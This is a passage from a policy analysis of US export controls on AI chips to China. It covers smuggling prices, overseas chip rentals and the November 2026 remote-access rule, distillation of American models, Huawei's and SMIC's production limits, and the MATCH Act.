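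Prices are better evidence than any of these totals that the restrictions now hurt. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that smugglers and legal importers were keeping the market well supplied. By December 2026, B300 servers had sold out in Shenzhen at about $3 million each and buyers were settling for H200s, H100s and even A100s, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). The same server cost about $550,000 in the United States. B300 rents had risen by almost 10% in China since mid-November, while in the United States they had fallen by about 7% since October.

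Some of this increase reflects growing demand for AI, and asking prices for the scarcest model exaggerate what the average Chinese developer pays. A company that bought smuggled chips in 2024 can also keep using them without paying more. But the shortage extends to old hardware. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with A100s, a chip from 2020 with about a third of an H100's computing power, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. A developer that must train on A100s needs about three times as many chips, more electricity and more engineering to finish the same run. Nobody has worked out how many months of delay the shortage causes.

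The break-even formula predicts that enforcement partly defeats itself, because each seizure makes the remaining chips more valuable and tempts new smugglers. But higher prices also mean that buyers can afford fewer chips, and enforcement can limit China's supply without stopping every shipment. Enforcers also have an advantage over drug police, because a few companies make all the chips and can record who buys them. BIS now requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and the Chip Security Act would add tracking of the chips themselves.

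More enforcement would probably be cheap for what it achieves. In 2025, CNAS backed a White House request to raise the agency's total budget by $122 million. If that money had stopped only 2% of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved that year, the cost would have been about $13,000 each, less than half the price of a chip.

Washington can also reduce smuggling by allowing more legal chip sales. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion in chips during the three-month H20 ban in 2025, and black-market demand seemed to fall after Washington lifted the ban, although nobody knows whether demand recovered once Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases. But weak chips are poor substitutes for smuggled Blackwells, and legal sales of stronger chips give China the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold.

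## Chinese use of American computing power and models from abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia's best chips in third countries, usually without breaking American rules. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips gave Chinese companies more than twice as much computing power as smuggled ones. Chinese developers also train their own models on the answers of American models, which requires no foreign chips.

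### Why export rules missed rented chips

Export rules apply when goods, software or technical information pass to someone abroad. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Suppose a Malaysian company legally buys 5,000 Blackwell chips, installs them in the Malaysian state of Johor, and rents them to a developer in Shenzhen. The developer sends its code and training data over the internet and downloads the finished model. The Malaysian company still owns the chips, and they never leave Johor.

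In January 2009, less than three years after Amazon began renting out servers, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It confirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company itself was. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy Blackwell chips, but it could rent the same chips from a local data centre without one.

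This difference matters in the case of Moonshot, the Beijing developer of Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but renting time on someone else's might not have. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 advice have good grounds to contest them.

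### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. King was not aware of any provider that shared the figure with the US government or the public. ChinaTalk's estimate of just over a million H100-equivalents is about 37% of China's total. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the rented share is 23% in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. If China's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 23% would be about 640,000.

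About two-thirds of this overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero, an economist, estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These figures include data centres that do ordinary computing, so they do not show how many AI chips are involved.

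ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the most important tenant. It accounts for most of the ties to China of Bridge and DayOne, the region's two largest China-linked operators. Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a ByteDance loan reportedly meant for data centres in the region, which implies a total of nearly $30 billion.

Chinese developers can probably train large models on chips abroad despite network delays. During training, the chips must exchange data with each other very quickly, but they can do that inside one building in Johor, while the developer in China only has to send instructions and check progress. ChinaTalk suggested that delays make chips abroad unsuitable for large training runs, but a ChinaTalk reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

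Moonshot seems to depend heavily on rented chips. It expects that losing all overseas computing would at least double the six months between its major releases. If release times depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that roughly half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. If some of the work does not depend on computing power, the share must be higher.

Hess (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot AI sought capacity from European cloud companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg found documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

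Chinese companies could see that Washington might restrict their rentals of Nvidia chips abroad. By August, BIS was already mapping these rentals (Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In early November, Nvidia reportedly set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers (Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Chinese developers then hurried to reserve capacity before the rules changed, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026), published four days before BIS announced its rule.

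### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations on 19 November. It still does not treat renting out computing power as an export. Instead, it controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese companies. A supplier has to answer four questions:

1. Is the product an advanced AI chip, or a server or other product that contains one? (HBM sold separately does not count.)
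2. Will a data centre use it to provide computing power to, or on behalf of, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau?
3. Will the data centre provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total?
4. Does the supplier have "knowledge" of this?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the supplier needs a licence, which BIS grants or refuses case by case. The data centre's location does not affect this requirement, although the rule separately requires licences for most chip shipments to five countries, including Malaysia.

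The limit equals about 760 H200s (12 million ÷ 15,800 per chip). An operator in Osaka could provide 700 H200s to Chinese developers without a licence under this section, but would need one to provide 800. For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is a little over 200 chips, fewer than the 256 in 32 standard servers.

Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It would prevent the largest training runs, since 760 H200s would need about four years to train Llama 3.1. But a Chinese developer can still do useful work below the threshold, because the same chips would need about five months to complete the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

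Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a company ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier whose customer has built a data centre for ByteDance can't avoid the rule by not asking who the tenant is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers' owners, including indirect ones.

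The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 500 H200s to Chinese customers would therefore together exceed the limit.

If the Osaka operator buys 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers and a year later decides to rent them to a developer in Shenzhen, it then needs a licence, even though the original sale was legal. The same would apply to a company that had bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not avoid the rule either, because the section has no *de minimis* exception.

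The 90-day grace period for data centres already above the threshold ends around 17 February 2027. If they continue their existing services without a licence after that, they "face future export restrictions". The threat is probably aimed at future purchases because BIS cannot block the shipment of chips that are already installed. Data centres that need the next generation of Nvidia chips therefore have a strong reason to comply, while those that plan to keep running their current chips have less to lose.

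The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. BIS considers them less of a security threat, but companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run recommender systems and also develop large AI models. The same chips can do either job, so checking whether the exemption applies requires knowing what a tenant is running as well as who it is.

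BIS must also enforce a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen" that before. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

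### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe it as bringing remote access under the same framework as physical shipments. They cite a Shanghai startup that used Blackwell systems through an arrangement in Indonesia.

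| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Supplying chips, or changing their use | Remote access itself |
| Threshold | 12 million TPP | For BIS to set |
| Chips inside the United States | Apparently not covered | Could be covered |
| Who can reverse it | The administration | Congress |
| Status on 8 December 2026 | In force | Passed by the House only |

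The Act would be most useful when no chips are exported. If an American cloud company buys chips from an American supplier and installs them in Ohio, an export rule has little to apply to, even if a customer in Beijing uses the chips remotely. The Act could cover that customer's access. It would also give BIS a clearer legal basis for stopping access to chips that operators abroad bought years ago.

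The bill passed the House by a large majority with support from both parties, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. The chip measures in the annual defence bill may produce a similar result.

### Ways round the rule

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold at every site by splitting its computing among many unconnected data centres. Renting 700 H200s at each of 20 sites, for example, would give it 14,000. This would work well for answering users' requests, because each request can go to a different site, but badly for a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Connecting the sites for such a run would probably make them "linked" under the rule. Splitting is therefore a bigger problem if the aim is to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve, or how many answers they can generate to improve their models, than if the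 aim is to limit large training runs.

It is also hard to trace a tenant's parent. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times. In such an arrangement, the data centre's owner may deal only with an intermediary. The rule covers computing provided indirectly, but an operator that asks reasonable questions and gets false answers may not have "knowledge". Malaysia has advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Operators can easily check for those seven, but a Chinese developer could rent through another company.

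Still, hiding a rental is in some ways harder than hiding a shipment. A smuggler has to deceive officials only until the chips reach China, but a disguised tenant has to keep up the deception for as long as it uses the chips. Throughout that time, the operator could notice something suspicious in the tenant's payments or its engineers' logins.

The rule also depends on help from governments that profit from the rentals. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Malaysia could lose some of this investment by enforcing the rule, but BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

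### Where the demand could go

If Chinese companies lose rented American chips, they may buy Chinese ones or use clouds built on them. The rule would then strengthen Huawei and take business from American companies. But ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese companies could not replace the rented chips quickly, because they would have to more than double their stock of Chinese-made chips or more than triple their stock of smuggled ones. Garcia Herrero adds that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a Cambricon chip perform 55–75% below the H100, and that AI chips compete with phone and car chips for SMIC's limited capacity.

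The American chips would also remain available to other customers. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres are already looking for American tenants, and quotes the head of the price-tracking firm Liquid Compute as saying they were "trying to broker it into the US".

B300 rental prices have recently risen in China and fallen in the United States, as one would expect if Chinese customers were losing access to chips abroad and competing harder for those at home. But a few weeks of prices are weak evidence, especially since existing contracts can continue until February. If the pattern lasts, the rule will have reduced China's computing power and slightly increased what is available to everyone else.

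### Whether rentals were easier to control

One argument for allowing rentals is that they are the easiest form of Chinese computing to monitor. A cloud company knows who holds the account, how many chips it uses and for how long. Even if the company can't read its customer's data, thousands of chips running at full power for weeks suggest a large training run. The company can also end the service within minutes. If restricting rentals pushes Chinese developers towards smuggled or domestic chips, American officials will lose both advantages.

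In practice, Washington was not using them. Officials could not monitor rentals to Chinese customers if providers were not reporting them, and BIS needed a special review in 2026 to find out how the market worked. No general rule required foreign data centres to stop serving Chinese developers. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales did require Chinese buyers to screen remote users, but only as a condition of their own licences (Federal Register, 2026).

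Ending the rental prevents a customer's next training run, but if it has already downloaded a finished model, it can keep using that model on other chips. Even a model as large as Llama 3.1 would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

The argument therefore supports licensed rentals more strongly than unregulated ones. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve a Chinese tenant on condition that the data centre reports how the tenant uses the chips and stops the service on request. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Washington will give up a source of information, as the critics say, but it will also withhold a large amount of computing power.

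### What distillation transfers

Chinese developers can also use American computing power indirectly through distillation, in which they train their own models on an American model's answers. Any customer can collect these answers, and distillation does not require access to the model's parameters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using the answers to build competing models.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about using American models to train Chinese ones. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

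That extra training needed very little computing power because the distillation started from a model Alibaba had already trained. If each example contained 2,000 tokens, the extra training took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than seven hours on one H200. Alibaba had trained the original model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took more than 800,000 times as much computation.

The Chinese model gains the skills shown in the answers, such as working through a mathematics problem. In a later project, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to write them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. If an American company charged $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, about the price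 of ten H200s.

Distillation does not reproduce everything the American model can do or provide the chips to run the new model for millions of users. It also works only after the American model is available, so it is better for catching up than for taking the lead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

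Chip controls do little to stop distillation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' parameters, but distillation doesn't need them. The main defence is for American AI companies to detect and block accounts that collect their models' answers, which is difficult because 5,000 questions from one account can look like ordinary use.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He said the company used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said that distillation could be legitimate and that he objected to covert theft.

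American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common worldwide and not in itself illegal.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American companies also build products on Chinese models. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of theirs.

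People on the two sides disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous. Each side also has an interest in its answer, because if distillation is the main cause, Washington can blame copying for China's progress and Chinese developers deserve less credit.

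Z.ai's recent delays provide some evidence for both views. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The new restrictions on computing could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

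Distillation must matter a good deal if better safeguards can delay a flagship model. Z.ai's own engineering may matter too. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters, and it says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

The next few months may not settle the question, because American companies tightened their safeguards around the time Washington restricted rentals. If Moonshot and Z.ai fall further behind in 2027, either change could be the cause. A better test would be a Chinese developer with plenty of chips at home that has lost access to American models' answers. If its models kept improving at the same pace, distillation would look much less important than Washington believes.

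## Chinese substitutes and lost American revenue

Nvidia earns money from a chip that later reaches Shenzhen illegally, and from one that a data centre in Johor rents to a Chinese developer. It earns nothing when the developer buys from Huawei. Many critics of the controls think this loss will grow, because each step makes the next more likely:

1. A ban on American chips sends Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers.
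2. The suppliers use the revenue and experience to make better chips.
3. American companies lose sales and cut their research.
4. China needs American technology less, and Washington loses leverage.

So far, the first step has happened, the second has partly happened, and the third has barely happened to the companies that design AI chips.

### Where Chinese demand went

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI server chips. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) cites analysts who expect the same two companies to gain the most.

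Chinese suppliers' market share can be misleading. Suppose Chinese companies buy 3 million Nvidia chips and 1 million Chinese ones in a year. After a ban, they buy 1.5 million Chinese chips and 150,000 smuggled ones. The domestic share rises from 25% to 91%, but Chinese suppliers have sold only 500,000 more chips, and China gets less than half as many chips in total as before.

Huawei is in roughly this position. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. A ban therefore guarantees Huawei's orders and lets it charge more, but does little to increase its output in the short run. Beijing's limits on H200 imports have much the same effect.

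### How many chips Huawei makes

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at four times the US government's figure. It considers the official figure far too low, partly because Huawei did not rely only on Chinese factories. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip that year, needs two dies.

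The higher estimate is more convincing, but it overstates how far China had replaced foreign suppliers. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

| Estimate or plan | Year | Output |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 2025 | up to 200,000 Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 Ascend chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascend chips |
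| Huawei's plan, as Bloomberg reported it | 2026 | up to 1.6 million Ascend dies |
| Cambricon's target | 2026 | 500,000 chips |

Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei counts chips, while the similar figure in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* counts dies. At two dies per chip, the plan IEEE ComSoc describes comes to about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. That plan dates from 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. Cambricon may miss its target because it competes with Huawei for production lines at SMIC, as Tom's Hardware points out.

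The 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia have the power of 23 million H100s. The best Ascend on sale in 2026, the 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, a chip from 2022.

Huawei plans to double that performance with the Ascend 960, which would bring it roughly level with the H100 and H200. Huawei had scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027, but Peddie reports that it has moved the training version up three quarters, to around the start of that year. The chip will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

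### Making processors with older lithography

Huawei's main problem with processors is lithography. The most advanced machines print circuits with 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water.

A single exposure at that wavelength is too coarse for a modern processor, so SMIC exposes the same layer two, three or four times with slightly different patterns. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that a 7-nanometre-class chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that SMIC must repeat about a dozen of the most critical ones. Chinese plants therefore need one and a half to two times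 as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. Each repeated exposure must also line up with the one before, which makes defects more likely.

SMIC's costs for its next process, the 5-nanometre class, are an estimated 40–50% above TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips work. If the 40–50% refers to the cost of a wafer, a 45% higher wafer cost and a 20% yield would make each working chip almost six times as expensive as TSMC's, assuming 80% of TSMC's chips work. Beijing may be willing to pay that, but making faulty chips also uses up factory time.

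SMIC has enough machines to make AI chips in large numbers. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, or 70% of its sales of that type. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that these could in theory process up to several million 7-nanometre wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's entire advanced capacity at only 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year, but they thought Huawei's AI chips would need less than half of it.

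### Why memory is easier to replace

In 2026, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than processors do. In recent trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

Huawei has relied heavily on stockpiled foreign components. The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took full effect four weeks after Washington announced it. In those four weeks alone, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China, enough for about 860,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

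In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese factories would supply enough HBM for only 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026, and that Huawei would make fewer than a million without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM suggests that they were right about the Chinese supply. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in total. Half are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, and another third use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

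The 950PR is a worse chip because its memory supplies data at only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the rate of the 910C. That is tolerable while a model processes a user's request but slow while it generates the answer, because the chip must then read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

China will probably catch up in memory sooner than in processors, for several reasons:

- **Lithography.** Memory makers can go a long way without EUV machines. The American company Micron used none in production until its 2025 generation.
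- **Stacking.** HBM gets its speed from the thousands of vertical wires between its layers, so a manufacturer can improve it without shrinking the circuits much.
- **Repairs.** A memory chip repeats the same tiny cell billions of times. Manufacturers add spare cells and use them to replace faulty ones, which is much harder to do across a processor.
- **Existing factories.** ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main producer of this kind of memory, was on course to make almost 15% of the world's supply in 2026. It can convert some of those lines to HBM.

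Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold, because Nvidia's processors will improve faster. Multiplying the two 2028 advantages gives Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year (1 ÷ (11 × 9) ≈ 0.01).

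### Whether lost sales make Chinese chips better

Chip sales can pay for a lot of engineering. If Huawei sold 1.5 million Ascends at an average of $15,000, it would take in $22.5 billion, nearly as much as its entire 2024 research budget of 180 billion yuan (about $25 billion). The average price is a guess based on Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for the best Ascend. The money helps most with software, memory, packaging and the links between chips, where Chinese engineers are already strong. Huawei can already connect 384 Ascends in one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. Extra revenue helps much less with lithography, because Huawei can't buy the equipment it most needs.

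Research on other export restrictions supports the idea that they encourage innovation in the countries they affect. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Laura Alfaro and colleagues studied China's limits on rare earth exports around 2010. They used patent, productivity and trade data to compare industries that depend heavily on rare earths with those that don't. Innovation and exports rose in the dependent industries outside China.

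*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by the economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, is less encouraging for China. It measures the separation between the two countries' technologies by how often each country's patents cite the other's. In fields with more separation, Chinese companies patented more but were less productive and less valuable. A patent count can rise because companies are reinventing something they used to buy. The data end before the 2022 chip controls.

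It is hard to say how much of China's progress the 2022 controls caused. In 2015, a year after setting up its national chip fund, Beijing adopted an industrial plan that aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, before the controls began that October. China also built world-leading battery and solar industries without any American ban to push it.

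The later controls pushed internet companies to help make Chinese chips usable, which a government plan alone had not achieved. But other controls limited production. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If so, the HBM ban has cut the number of chips Huawei could make by more than half.

### What American companies have lost

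The best evidence of harm to American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in April 2024. They traced which American companies supplied which Chinese ones, then compared suppliers whose customers became subject to export controls with those whose customers did not.

The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, which reduced their combined market value by $130 billion. Their profitability, employment and bank lending also fell. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers offset these losses with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

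These results cover suppliers in many industries. Unlike Nvidia, most of those suppliers had no AI boom to replace their lost sales. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from companies headquartered in China and Hong Kong fell by $5.3 billion, while its total revenue rose by more than $80 billion. Its research spending had already grown from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025.

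Nvidia could still have earned more. In August 2025 Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, about 12% of the company's data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can make up most of that money by selling to other customers. If it can make 100 chips and has orders for 150, of which 30 are Chinese, it will sell 100 with or without a ban, and will lose only the higher price that extra bidders might have paid.

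If Nvidia could make 150 chips, it would lose 30 sales under the same ban. The critics' third step is therefore a reasonable worry about a future glut. The worry already applies to chips designed for China, such as the H20, because they have few other buyers.

Equipment makers are more exposed. In fiscal 2024, China accounted for 37% of Applied Materials' revenue and 42% of Lam Research's, partly because Chinese plants were stockpiling machines before further restrictions. Foreign rivals can also take the orders that American companies must refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tighter controls, warns of a "worst of both worlds" in which China still gets the machines and American companies lose the business.

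### Why chips and machines differ

An H200 sold to ByteDance might take a sale from Huawei. A lithography machine sold to SMIC helps Huawei make chips for years. Going by Fedasiuk and Torres' figures, an immersion machine costs roughly $55–80 million. The same money would buy 2,000 to 3,000 H200s, which would add to China's computing power only once. (SMIC also needs many other machines before it can make anything.)

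Huawei can replace Nvidia in China only if its suppliers can expand, so those who want to keep China dependent on Nvidia should favor strict controls on chipmaking equipment. Those who want to deny China computing power also favor them. This makes equipment controls easier to defend than chip controls, on which the two groups disagree.

Equipment may also give Washington a more effective threat than chips, because immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this servicing a major gap in the controls, since Dutch and Japanese companies can still service machines they could no longer sell to the same plants.

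The substitution argument applies to machines too. In November 2024 a CSIS study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, described two Chinese responses: "designing out" American equipment by buying or developing a comparable product, and "designing around" it by using a method that does not need that kind of equipment. The study uses case studies to show how substitution happens, but does not measure how much of it the controls cause.

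Huawei has created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, which recently raised $2.8 billion. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of foreign machines, some for its own plants and some to take apart and copy. SMIC is testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine designed for much older chips. But Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so substitution is much slower here than in memory or chip design.

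### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures in the annual defence bill, is meant to stop allied companies from selling what American ones cannot. As introduced on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gave officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. If a government refused, Washington would itself control the machines made by that country's companies, either directly or because they contain American parts. ASML's machines, for example, use light sources made by Cymer in California.

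That version required countrywide controls, with a policy of refusing licences, on all immersion lithography machines and on several tools used to make memory. It also barred supplies to Chinese toolmakers. After industry protests, its sponsor offered a narrower text. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that the new text had dropped the countrywide limits on one type of etching machine, made by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. It kept the limits on immersion machines and barred foreign companies from supplying any plant of SMIC, CXMT or the memory maker YMTC that could not buy American tools. Companies would still need licences to service machines in such plants, but officials would no longer have to refuse them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) records the committee's approval on 22 April.

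The text released on 8 December keeps the 150-day deadline and the threat to extend American controls, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보. The text names ASML's immersion machines and advanced bonding tools, which join the layers of an HBM stack. Patel and colleagues doubt that bonding tools matter much, because older ones do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. They think the machines that make the vertical connections through each layer matter more, and Japanese companies could still sell those to CXMT in 2025. The April version named those machines.

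The Act exempts plants in China that already exist when it becomes law, as long as they are still owned and operated by a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the restricted countries. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep equipping their current Chinese plants (홍, 2026, *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*). The April version already included this exemption. Without it, the Act would have restricted two companies from an allied country during a memory shortage and given their customers a reason to turn to CXMT.

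The Dutch government has called the Act's reach beyond American borders unacceptable. The country has a lot to lose, since ASML sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Fedasiuk and Torres favor persuading the Netherlands first and using American jurisdiction only as a last resort.

The deadline also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did before the HBM ban. If the president signs the bill in late December, the 150 days will run until about the end of May 2027. Lithography equipment takes much longer to build than memory, but ASML could deliver machines it has already built, and Chinese plants could stock up on spare parts.

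## Controls based on country, and the case against them

The MATCH Act would exempt Samsung's existing plants in China because Samsung is a South Korean company. A rule based on the plants' location would treat them like the Chinese factories around them. American chip controls use "country" to mean both a company's nationality and a plant's location, and also in a third sense that matters when someone rents a chip over a network.

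### Three country tests

A rule can depend on any of three places:

- the destination, where the chip physically goes
- the location of use, where the person using the chip is
- the headquarters of the buyer or user, or of the company at the top of its chain of owners, which BIS calls the ultimate parent

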